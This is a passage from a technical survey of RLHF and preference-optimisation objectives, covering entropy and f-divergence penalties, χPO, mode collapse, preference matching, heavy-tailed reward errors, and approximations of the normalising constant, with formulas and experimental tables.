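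They suggest that a coefficient of 100 worked best because higher entropy prevents the model from degenerating. But the closed-form optimum at α = 100 is close to uniform over all possible texts. The trained model didn't write gibberish, so it can't have been near that optimum. A simpler explanation is that such a large coefficient makes the loss almost vanish once the preferred response's log-probability is higher by 0.05 nats, so training has little effect on a pair after putting it in the right order.

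DPO was sensitive to its coefficient, β. Halving β from its best value of 0.01 to 0.005 cut the score to 12.36, and a second model, Tulu 2, degenerated at the same setting. The score also depended on the reference model. It rose to 20.25 with a stronger Mistral model as the reference, just below the 20.55 that the stronger model got on its own. The best setting with this reference was β = 1, which keeps π* fairly close to the reference, so part of the gain may have come from imitating it. The same reference made Tulu 2 worse than before training, while using a Llama 3 model as the reference improved it slightly.

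### Online training with an entropy bonus

If SimPO roughly solves a maximum-entropy problem offline, one would hope that reinforcement learning could solve the same problem online. Çağatan and Akgün tried this with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation task. They first fitted a reward model r_φ, then trained with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no value network. The two versions maximised

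r_φ(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) and r_φ(x,y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x).

The second divides by length because otherwise the policy could increase entropy just by writing more. The KL runs used β = 0.05, and the entropy runs covered six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries with human-written ones. "Over-optimised" in the table means the reward model's score kept rising while the summaries got worse.

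| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy, 10⁻⁷ | Entropy, 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Over-optimised | Stable, better than supervised model | Not run |
| 2.8B | Stable | Over-optimised | Over-optimised, no better than supervised model | Same as at 10⁻⁷ |
| 6.9B | Stable | Over-optimised | Stable | Not run |

Even where entropy training worked, the entropy bonus doesn't seem to have been the reason. At the low learning rate, the 1B model had a similar win rate with the bonus coefficient set to zero. The bonus shrank over time in stable runs and grew in over-optimised ones.

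The size of the bonus helps explain this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a policy that picks tokens at random has an entropy of 10.8 nats per token. At a coefficient of 0.01, the bonus is only 0.11, which hardly influences training because the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of about 1. At 0.5, the bonus is 5.4, large enough to reward nonsense. The KL penalty also contains an entropy bonus, as shown earlier, but it adds a reward for text that the reference model finds likely. Without that second term, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back once it drifts, and the bonus grows as its responses become less likely.

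Çağatan and Akgün tested in two ways whether the objective caused the instability. First, they limited each update of the 2.8B model far more tightly, with a clipping range of 10⁻⁴ instead of 0.2. The policy still moved further with each update and ended up over-optimised. Second, they reversed the sign of the bonus, rewarding low entropy. The 1B model then trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and with the 0.05 coefficient its win rate was competitive with the KL version. For the 2.8B model, no coefficient gave a stable improvement. The entropy bonus thus contributes to the instability, but reversing it does not always make training stable.

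Each configuration had only one run. The 2.8B model oddly did worse than both the smaller and the larger one. This could be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain why it failed at all six coefficients. All the runs used one task and one family of fairly weak models, so larger models might behave differently.

### Why the offline version works better

By the derivation, the two versions share an optimum, at least before SimPO's additions. Online training moves towards that optimum by generating new text, and whenever the reward model overrates some of it, the policy learns to generate more like it. Offline training uses only the responses in the data, which a great many policies fit equally well, as shown earlier. Since offline training starts from the supervised model and takes small steps, it will usually stop at a policy that still generates text like the supervised model's.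 The starting point therefore partly replaces π_ref, which keeps the policy close to the supervised model in DPO.

If that is right, SimPO should fail when the steps are large, and it did when Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO. Every margin they tried led to over-optimisation, and larger margins made it worse. SimPO performed well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. They credit the margin with some of SimPO's stability, but also note that the original SimPO experiments got results comparable to DPO's without a margin (γ = 0). Larger models seem to tolerate higher learning rates, since one published SimPO recipe for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than DPO.

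For online training, *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) keeps the KL penalty but replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's past parameters.

### The general formula

KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. Each one averages a convex function f of the ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x):

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(u), with f(1) = 0.

To maximise E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π_ref), attach a multiplier λ(x) to the rule that probabilities add up to one. If every response keeps some probability, setting the derivative to zero gives

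r(x,y) = β f′(u) + λ(x).

Write h for the inverse function of f′. The best policy is then

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) h( (r(x,y) − λ(x))/β ).

The unknown λ(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared, just as β log Z(x) does. With the KL penalty, h is an exponential, which turns λ(x) into the factor 1/Z(x). With most other penalties, λ(x) stays inside h and has to be found numerically.

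*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which this is valid. The reference policy must give every response some probability, and f′ must be invertible and undefined at zero. For the penalties the paper uses, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Lowering a response's probability towards zero therefore eventually raises the penalty faster than any finite reward could offset, so the best policy never lowers it all the way to zero. If f′ stays finite near zero, a poor response can get a probability of exactly zero. The constraint that probabilities can't be negative then adds a separate multiplier for that response, which doesn't cancel.

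The table applies five penalties to the running example at β = 1.

| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | u log u | log u + 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | −log u | −1/u | 0.212, 0.222, 0.566 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | log(2u/(1+u)) | 0.061, 0.126, 0.813 |
| Chi-squared | ½(u−1)² | u − 1 | 0.150, 0.390, 0.460 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | ½(u−1)² + u log u | u + log u | 0.326, 0.335, 0.339 |

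The strength of the penalty at a given β depends on the divergence. For policies close to π_ref, the Jensen-Shannon penalty is half as strong as the KL penalty, and the chi-squared plus KL penalty is twice as strong as the KL penalty.

Only chi-squared on its own breaks the condition. This causes no problem at β = 1, where all three responses keep some probability, but at β = 0.5 the best policy is (0, 0.36, 0.64). Calculating the rewards from that policy gives a gap of 1.6 between responses 3 and 1, but the true gap is 2. Any lower reward for response 1 would give the same policy, so the policy no longer determines the reward.

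For penalties that meet the condition, Wang and colleagues train on

−log σ( β f′(u₊) − β f′(u₋) ),

where u₊ and u₋ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. They compared several penalties on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy in the next table is on preference pairs, and the last column gives the share of distinct two-word sequences in the output.

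| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct pairs of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Alpha-divergence, halfway between the two KLs | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues present this as a trade-off between accuracy and diversity. But an accuracy of 54.3 per cent is hardly better than guessing, and a model that learned little from the preferences would also keep most of its original diversity. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the penalties at equal accuracy. Jensen-Shannon looks harmless here, though its gain in diversity is small.

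### Chi-squared plus KL

The last row of the first table comes from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They wanted the chi-squared penalty because it measures how badly errors in a fitted reward can mislead a policy. Suppose the reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from π_ref. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average error on responses from another policy π is at most

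ε √C, where C = E_π[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ].

C measures coverage. It equals 1 for the reference policy, and 100 for a policy that always gives a response to which π_ref assigns probability 0.01. The chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2, so penalising it directly penalises a large C. However far the policy moves from π_ref, ε√C − βC/2 never exceeds ε²/(2β), so the penalty limits what the policy can gain from errors in the reward. KL grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref and gives no such limit.

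The KL term is there for the algebra. It restores the infinite slope at zero, so that λ(x) cancels, and Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for any positive weight on it up to that of the chi-squared term. Their method, χPO, is DPO with u + log u in place of log u:

−log σ( β(u₊ + log u₊) − β(u₋ + log u₋) ).

They also clip the difference inside σ, since the ratio for a long response can be enormous. The closed-form optimum is

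π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) W( exp( (r(x,y) − λ(x))/β ) ),

where W, the Lambert function, gives the number w that solves w e^w = z for a given z.

Under this policy, no ratio u exceeds 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the rewards. The ratios average 1 under π_ref, so some response has u ≤ 1 and hence u + log u ≤ 1. Every other response then has u + log u ≤ 1 + R/β, and so u ≤ 1 + R/β. For scores between −5 and 5, the limit is 11 at β = 1 and 501 at β = 0.02, compared with 22,000 and e^500 under KL alone.

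Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of any chosen policy's by at most a constant times

√( C log(N/δ) / n ),

where C is the chosen policy's coverage, N is the number of policies the network can represent and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match. For DPO, earlier results require coverage of every policy that training might return.

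In their illustration, π_ref gives a probability of 0.5 to a safe response with a reward of 0.5, and 0.0005 to each of two rare responses with rewards of 1 and 0. All other responses have a reward of 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14 per cent chance that neither rare response appears, and the fitted reward may then swap their rewards. If it does, the KL optimum at β = 0.05 gives 96 per cent of its probability to the rare response with a true reward of 0, for an average true reward of 0.02. Adding the chi-squared term reduces that share to 0.5 per cent and raises the average to 0.50. KL alone does nearly as well at β = 0.15, with an average of 0.47, so most of the benefit of the chi-squared term here is that it reduces the harm from a badly chosen β. Huang and colleagues have a more elaborate example in which DPO fails at every β.

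The theorem assumes that the network can represent the closed-form optimum and that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The paper shows that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for general preferences, which need not follow that model. The constant also contains e^(2R), about 22,000 when rewards span 5 points, so the theorem describes how the error shrinks but doesn't guarantee a small error for any realistic data set.

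In experiments similar to the illustration, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries. They ran each setting three times and used GPT-4o to judge the results.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
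| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too small, and some of it must come from χPO's heavier penalty at the same β. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce these results.

### Learning rates for any penalty

The guarantee for χPO applies to a fixed data set. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) analyses online training, in which people compare new responses in every round, for every penalty that meets Wang and colleagues' condition. The first of its two algorithms adds a bonus to a response's estimated reward when that estimate is uncertain. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows like log T. The second algorithm's shortfall falls like 1/T, and it doesn't need to calculate the uncertainty,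 which takes a lot of computation. It samples responses using a distribution proportional to π_ref h′, where h′ is the slope of h, because a small error in the reward changes the policy a lot where h is steep. With a probability of at most one half, both responses in a round come from this distribution. Otherwise, one comes from a version tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low ones. Under KL, h′ equals h, so the untilted distribution is the current policy.

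The penalty affects the constant in the first bound through the largest value of h′/h, a ratio that equals 1/(u f″(u)). The ratio is 1 for KL and u for KL(π_ref‖π), which can be large. For chi-squared plus KL, which they write without the factor of ½, it is 1/(1 + 2u), which is always below 1. In simulations with ten possible actions and rewards linear in 25 features, the combined penalty did lead to smaller shortfalls than KL.

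That doesn't make it the better choice for a language model, because Wu and colleagues measure each shortfall in penalised reward, relative to the best policy under the same penalty. A heavier penalty keeps that best policy closer to π_ref, where errors in the reward matter less. This makes the best policy easier to match, but its true reward may be lower.

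## What the optimal policy looks like, 2024 to 2026

Suppose the reward describes what people want, the network can represent any policy, and training reaches the closed-form optimum π*. A developer may still be unhappy with the result, because π* can give almost all its probability to one response when several are good.

### The ratio of two responses

Z(x) cancels when one divides the formula for one response by the formula for another:

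π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] · exp( (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β ).

The reward gap is in the exponent, so linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. In the running example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the third response has a probability of 0.53 at β = 1 and 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work through the consequences in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. At β = 0.001, a value developers often use, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely as another response with the same probability under the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that 52.5 per cent of people prefer the better response. The optimal policy would therefore almost never give the response that the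 other 47.5 per cent prefer. A plain entropy bonus with the same weight has the same effect.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It infers that the policy can't collapse because every response with nonzero probability under the reference policy keeps a nonzero probability. This rules out collapse only in a formal sense, since at β = 0.1 the first response in the example keeps a probability of five in a billion.

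If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential in their probability ratio is 1, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another with the same reward, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that lost diversity follows from the objective, so a better optimiser would not prevent it. This is hard to dispute for unequal rewards and a small β. For equal rewards, "collapse" seems the wrong word, since the optimum is exactly as lopsided as the starting model. They also reject the popular explanation that minimising KL(π‖π*) makes a policy concentrate on a single peak of its target, since a policy flexible enough to match the target would reproduce all its peaks. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Mode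 Collapse* both adopt that explanation.

### Changing the reward to keep good answers

The ratio formula also shows when two responses have the same probability under π*, which is when

r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁) = β log( π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ).

GX-Chen and colleagues use this condition in a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer picks a threshold τ. Among the sampled responses that score at least τ, the method finds the one that the reference policy considers most likely, z, and gives each of the others the reward

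r(x,z) + β log( π_ref(z|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

When this replaces the reward in the closed-form optimum, π_ref(y|x) cancels, and every response above the threshold gets the same probability as z. With τ = 1 and β = 0.1, responses 2 and 3 in the example each get half the probability, and response 1 gets 0.004 per cent.

MARA ignores all differences above the threshold. In the example, 73 per cent of people prefer response 3 to response 2, but MARA treats the two the same. The reference policy also no longer limits how likely high-scoring text is. If the reward model overrates a strange response, MARA's target policy produces it as often as a good one. The danger is limited because the policy has to sample such a response first.

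In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts and measured its reward under two reward models, only one of which they had used in training. The last column gives the number of distinct kinds of answer the model produced.

| Training | Reward used in training | Second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
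| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA with KL(π‖π_ref) | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with KL(π_ref‖π) | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 in the third column and 0.25 in the fourth, so only the last row differs much from ordinary training, by roughly two standard errors. Ordinary training itself had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers. MARA did no better than GRPO or RLOO on a measure of diversity in meaning. In two drug-design tasks, it increased the number of different high-scoring molecules by 4 to 12 per cent, though their broad structure was no more varied.

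The clearest result came from an artificial task in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to produce either "1" or "2" at random and earned a reward of 1 for either. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and followed the required format just as well.

But the ordinary runs don't quite fit the theory. Both answers had the same reward, so π* would give them in the same proportions as the reference model. Most of the collapsed runs settled on "1", which was more likely under the reference model, but some evidently settled on "2", which π* would not make the more likely answer. Something must have happened during training that the formula for the optimum doesn't describe.

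### Pass-or-fail rewards

Equal rewards are the norm in mathematics and programming, where a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Let A be the probability that the reference policy passes on a given problem. The closed-form optimum multiplies the weight of every passing answer by e^(1/β), so its pass rate is

μ = A e^(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A e^(1/β) ).

As β approaches zero, μ approaches 1 and the passing answers keep their relative proportions. The limit is the reference policy conditioned on passing. One could sample from it without training by drawing answers from the reference policy and discarding those that fail.

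Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that, of all the policies that always pass, the reference policy conditioned on passing has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy. The divergence is −log A, where A is the reference policy's pass rate, or 2.3 nats if it passes one time in ten. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives all the correct answers in the reference policy's proportions. An arbitrarily small penalty makes the more varied policy score higher.

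Solving the pass-rate formula for β gives

1/β = log( μ/(1−μ) ) + log( (1−A)/A ).

A target pass rate of 90 per cent requires β = 0.23 if the reference policy's pass rate, A, is 0.1, and β = 0.46 if A is 0.5. Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate and working out β from it, since the same β gives different pass rates for different models. At β = 0.1, the pass rate would be 96 per cent even on a problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts.

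In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance of at least one success in many attempts. The closed-form optimum can't produce this pattern, because it solves every problem at least as often as the reference policy does. The fall must come from a network that can't represent the optimum, training that doesn't reach it, or poor generalisation to new problems.

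Dymetman attributes the loss of diversity to the network, which can easily learn to repeat one correct answer but must coordinate its choices at every token to give all the correct answers in the right proportions. In his example, sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three pass if the first token equals the last. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the reference policy produces a passing sequence 35 per cent of the time. The trained policy chooses its last token based only on the middle one. It gave 97 per cent of its probability to 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97 per cent to 000 alone at β = 0.1.

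The network's limits explain only part of this. If a policy of this kind always passes, each middle token must determine both the first and the last, so the policy can produce at most three different sequences. But if it spread its probability over 000, 111 and 222 in the reference policy's proportions, it would pass as often as a policy that gives only 000, with a smaller divergence, and so score higher on the objective. The drop from three sequences to one therefore looks like a failure of gradient ascent. Dymetman also found a policy by minimising the opposite KL divergence from the conditioned reference policy, which was more diverse but passed only 39 per cent of the time.

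### A bias towards answers that are already common

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that maximising average reward is itself the cause, even for a policy with a separate logit for every answer. If answer i has probability p_i and its reward exceeds the current average by a_i, the gradient of the average reward with respect to its logit is p_i a_i. Under gradient ascent in very small steps,

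d/dt log( p_i/p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

When two answers are equally good, the more common one gains probability faster because its advantage is multiplied by a larger probability. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, which earn the same reward, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise. When training has reduced the probability of the wrong answer to 1 per cent, the correct answers have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.04, and their ratio has grown from 3 to 24.

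Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call the collapse inevitable and say that the equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties. A KL penalty in the objective adds −β log(π/π_ref) to each answer's reward, which counts against an answer that has become too common. In their idealised setting, the policy then stops changing only at π*, where the ratio is 3 again. With a small β, though, this correction is weak, and training may stop long before it has much effect. Their account therefore helps to explain how policies lose diversity that π* would keep. It also fits the "1" or "2" experiment, where an early lead due to chance could have decided which answer won.

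To fix this, they divide each answer's reward by the answer's frequency among the responses sampled for the same prompt. Without a KL penalty, training then reaches equilibrium when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, and measured what share of those answers the trained model could find.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
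|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, and both versions had a KL penalty. The paper also reports large gains on the two drug-design tasks that GX-Chen and colleagues used. But on one task its baseline found one good molecule, while GX-Chen and colleagues' baseline found 5,433, so the results aren't comparable.

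The remedy suits pass-or-fail rewards better than rewards learned from preferences. In the running example, it would give probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Adding 1 to every reward would change these to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, even though preference comparisons can't distinguish the two sets of rewards. The method also requires a way to tell when two responses contain the same answer, which is easy for a graph but hard for an essay.

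### Matching the raters' proportions

When people disagree because their tastes differ, one might want a model's answers to vary as people's choices do. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call a policy "preference matching" if

π(y|x) = exp( r(x,y) ) / Σ_{y′} exp( r(x,y′) ).

If 70 per cent of raters prefer one response to another, such a policy gives the preferred response in 70 per cent of the cases where it gives one of the two. This policy is optimal under an entropy bonus with α = 1, the temperature at which its choices match the raters' preferences when k = 1.

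Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other regulariser of a certain kind will do. Suppose the policy maximises the average of r(x,y) + R(π(y|x)), where R is some function of a response's probability. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant.

A matching policy has r = log π + constant. Substituting this and noting that R + πR′ is the derivative of πR gives

(πR)′ = −log π + constant,

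and hence R = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. Neither constant affects the best policy, since C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of responses. Only the entropy term remains.

A KL penalty, by contrast, multiplies the raters' odds by the reference policy's. Suppose that 30 per cent of raters prefer y₂ to y₁, but the reference policy gives y₁ 99 times as often. At β = 1, the optimal policy chooses y₂ over y₁ only 0.4 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case of this effect preference collapse. A smaller β weakens the reference policy's influence but exaggerates the majority's preference. At β = 0.1, if the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy chooses y₂ only 0.02 per cent of the time.

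When Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies to each prompt, the reference model usually gave one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect the gap in probability comes from differences in length.

The entropy bonus alone produced unnatural text. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability per token) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore switched to using an entropy bonus where the reference probability is above a threshold, set between 0.1 and 0.5, and a KL penalty where it is below. Hardly any long response has a probability that high, so the threshold presumably applies to single tokens, but their theorem covers only whole responses.

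The mixed objective brought the policy's relative preferences for pairs of sampled replies closer to the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 at β = 1, and from 1.53 to 1.33 at β = 0.1. For OPT-1.3B, the best result was a fall from 1.16 to 0.68. But at β = 1, with the threshold at 0.3, Llama's replies more than doubled in length, from 108 to 254 tokens, and its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. This drop is odd for a method based on an entropy bonus, and it makes the closer match harder to interpret as greater diversity.

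Matching isn't always desirable either. If 12 per cent of raters choose a wrong answer to a factual question, a matching policy will reproduce their mistake. Xiao and colleagues accept this and want matching only for prompts that depend on opinion or taste. Even for those prompts, a matching policy copies raters' carelessness along with their real differences in taste, because comparisons mix the two, as the discussion of k and attention showed.

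### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The analysis so far assumes that the reward is correct. In practice, a reward model's score U is the true value V of a response plus an error X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how often extreme errors occur. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

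A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(ct) P(U > t) grows without limit for every c > 0. Responses that score above t contribute at least

e^(t/β) P(U > t)

to the normalising constant Z(x). If scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, this quantity has no limit either, so Z(x) is infinite for every β and no optimal policy exists. A policy can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

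The construction is simple. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², and take t to be a million. The reference policy produces such a response once in 10^12 attempts. A new policy that produces one every 100,000 attempts raises the average score by at least 10. Its divergence is only about

10^(−5) · log( 10^(−5)/10^(−12) ) − 10^(−5) ≈ 0.00015 nats.

If the scores were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.017.

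If the responses' true value V is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can change its average only slightly, so nearly all the gain in score comes from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as β falls.

To see which case is realistic, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but policy training starts from a model whose outputs are much closer to the Llama texts.

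Sampling can miss very rare responses, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own replies, and its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 in average score at a divergence of 13 nats. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, where a tiny divergence brings a huge gain. The search doesn't rule out better sequences, and two reward models are a small sample.

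A model that reads texts of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical concern is whether they behave that way over the range that training can reach. Developers can prevent the problem by capping the reward.

Light-tailed errors alone do not make a reward model safe to optimise. The theorem that gives a favourable result for such errors also assumes they are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to violate this assumption.

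## Estimating the normalising constant, 2024 to 2026

DPO avoids the normalising constant Z(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Often, though, a developer has only one response and a number, such as a rating or the share of tests that a program passed. There is then no second Z(x) to cancel the first, but the inverted formula still holds:

r(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

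A developer who knows Z(x) can use the left side as a target and train the policy to minimise

( r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) )².

The running example has reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the targets are the implicit rewards given earlier, −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973.

Giving each response its own target also reveals errors that comparing pairs can miss. In the coverage counterexample from Song and colleagues, two implicit rewards were each 0.1 too low, but DPO's loss was still at its minimum. The single-response loss would penalise both errors.

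Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so one can in principle estimate it by sampling. The methods below either estimate it this way or avoid having to.

### Differences in reward

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, kept the pair but used numerical rewards. Their method samples two responses, y and y′, and minimises

( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) − β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) + β log( π_θ(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x) ) )²,

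where π_t is the policy at the start of the current round. Z(x) cancels as in DPO, but the loss also uses the size of the reward gap. If a reward model merely marks the higher-scoring response as preferred, DPO gets the same label for a gap of 0.1 as for a gap of 5. The label for a given pair never varies either, which creates the problem of unanimous votes.

GPT-4 compared Pythia models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. The table gives the models' win rates in per cent. "Iterative DPO" means DPO on new responses labelled by the reward model.

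| Model size | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 53.7 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.4 | Not run | 77.6 | 78.1 |

REBEL's policies diverged slightly further from the starting model than PPO's at the two smaller model sizes, which may explain part of the gain. The PPO result for the largest model came from another paper. In a separate test with Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO and one round of REBEL used the same pairs of responses. The length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9 to 44.9 with DPO and to 48.3 with REBEL.

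### The mean reward as a shortcut

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, trained a reasoning model with a variant of online mirror descent, which repeatedly solves the KL-penalised problem with the latest policy as the reference. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, give its objective, which the later model Kimi K2 also used:

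( log( π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) − ( r(x,y) − r̄(x) )/β )².

Here r̄(x) is the average reward of the responses sampled for the prompt. It takes the place of β log Z(x). To find the error, average both sides of the inverted formula over the reference policy:

β log Z(x) − E_ref[r] = β KL(π_ref‖π*).

The mean reward is therefore never too high, and it is accurate only if the best policy stays close to the reference. For large β, the error is about the variance of the reward divided by 2β. In the running example:

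| β | Mean reward | β log Z | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.839 | 1.139 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.027 | 0.327 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.861 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.731 | 0.031 |

At β = 1, the shortcut sets targets of −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3 for the three responses. No policy can meet all three, because its probabilities would add up to 1.39. Xu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited samples from π_t, training instead produces the best policy under a KL penalty plus a chi-squared penalty whose weight depends on the rewards. In the example, this policy is (0.225, 0.322, 0.453), which is closer to the reference policy than π*, which is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). χPO uses the same combination of penalties, but here it is a side effect of the approximation.

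The side effect matters most when β is small and correct answers are rare. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.05. If the current policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, the closed-form optimum solves it more than 99.9999 per cent of the time, but the shortcut's target is only 38 per cent. The shortcut's target rises to 90 per cent if the current policy solves the problem 10 per cent of the time.

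Using the mean reward instead of an estimate of Z(x) helps when samples are few. Suppose the policy gives 16 answers to a problem, and the target log-ratio for each answer depends on the other 15. If all 15 are wrong, a wrong answer's target is 0. If one of the 15 is right, the target drops to −17.3 with the estimate of Z(x), but only to −1.3 with the mean reward.

In experiments on mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues found that regression with an estimated Z(x) was highly unstable and could collapse, even at a much larger β, while the shortcut trained stably. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the shortcut averaged 19.6 per cent on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, against 13.8 for GRPO. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it averaged 44.0, against 32.2 for GRPO. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that reweights whole responses instead of tokens, matched the shortcut's 44.0 on the larger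 model but scored 13.8 on the smaller one. The shortcut's score on the smaller model ranged from 17.6 to 19.6 across three values of β, with no clear trend, so differences of two points probably mean little.

The summary *Scaling RL with LLMs* reports that Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 on AIME and 96.2 on MATH 500, both mathematics tests. Those scores reflect the whole training process, so they don't show how much the shortcut contributed.

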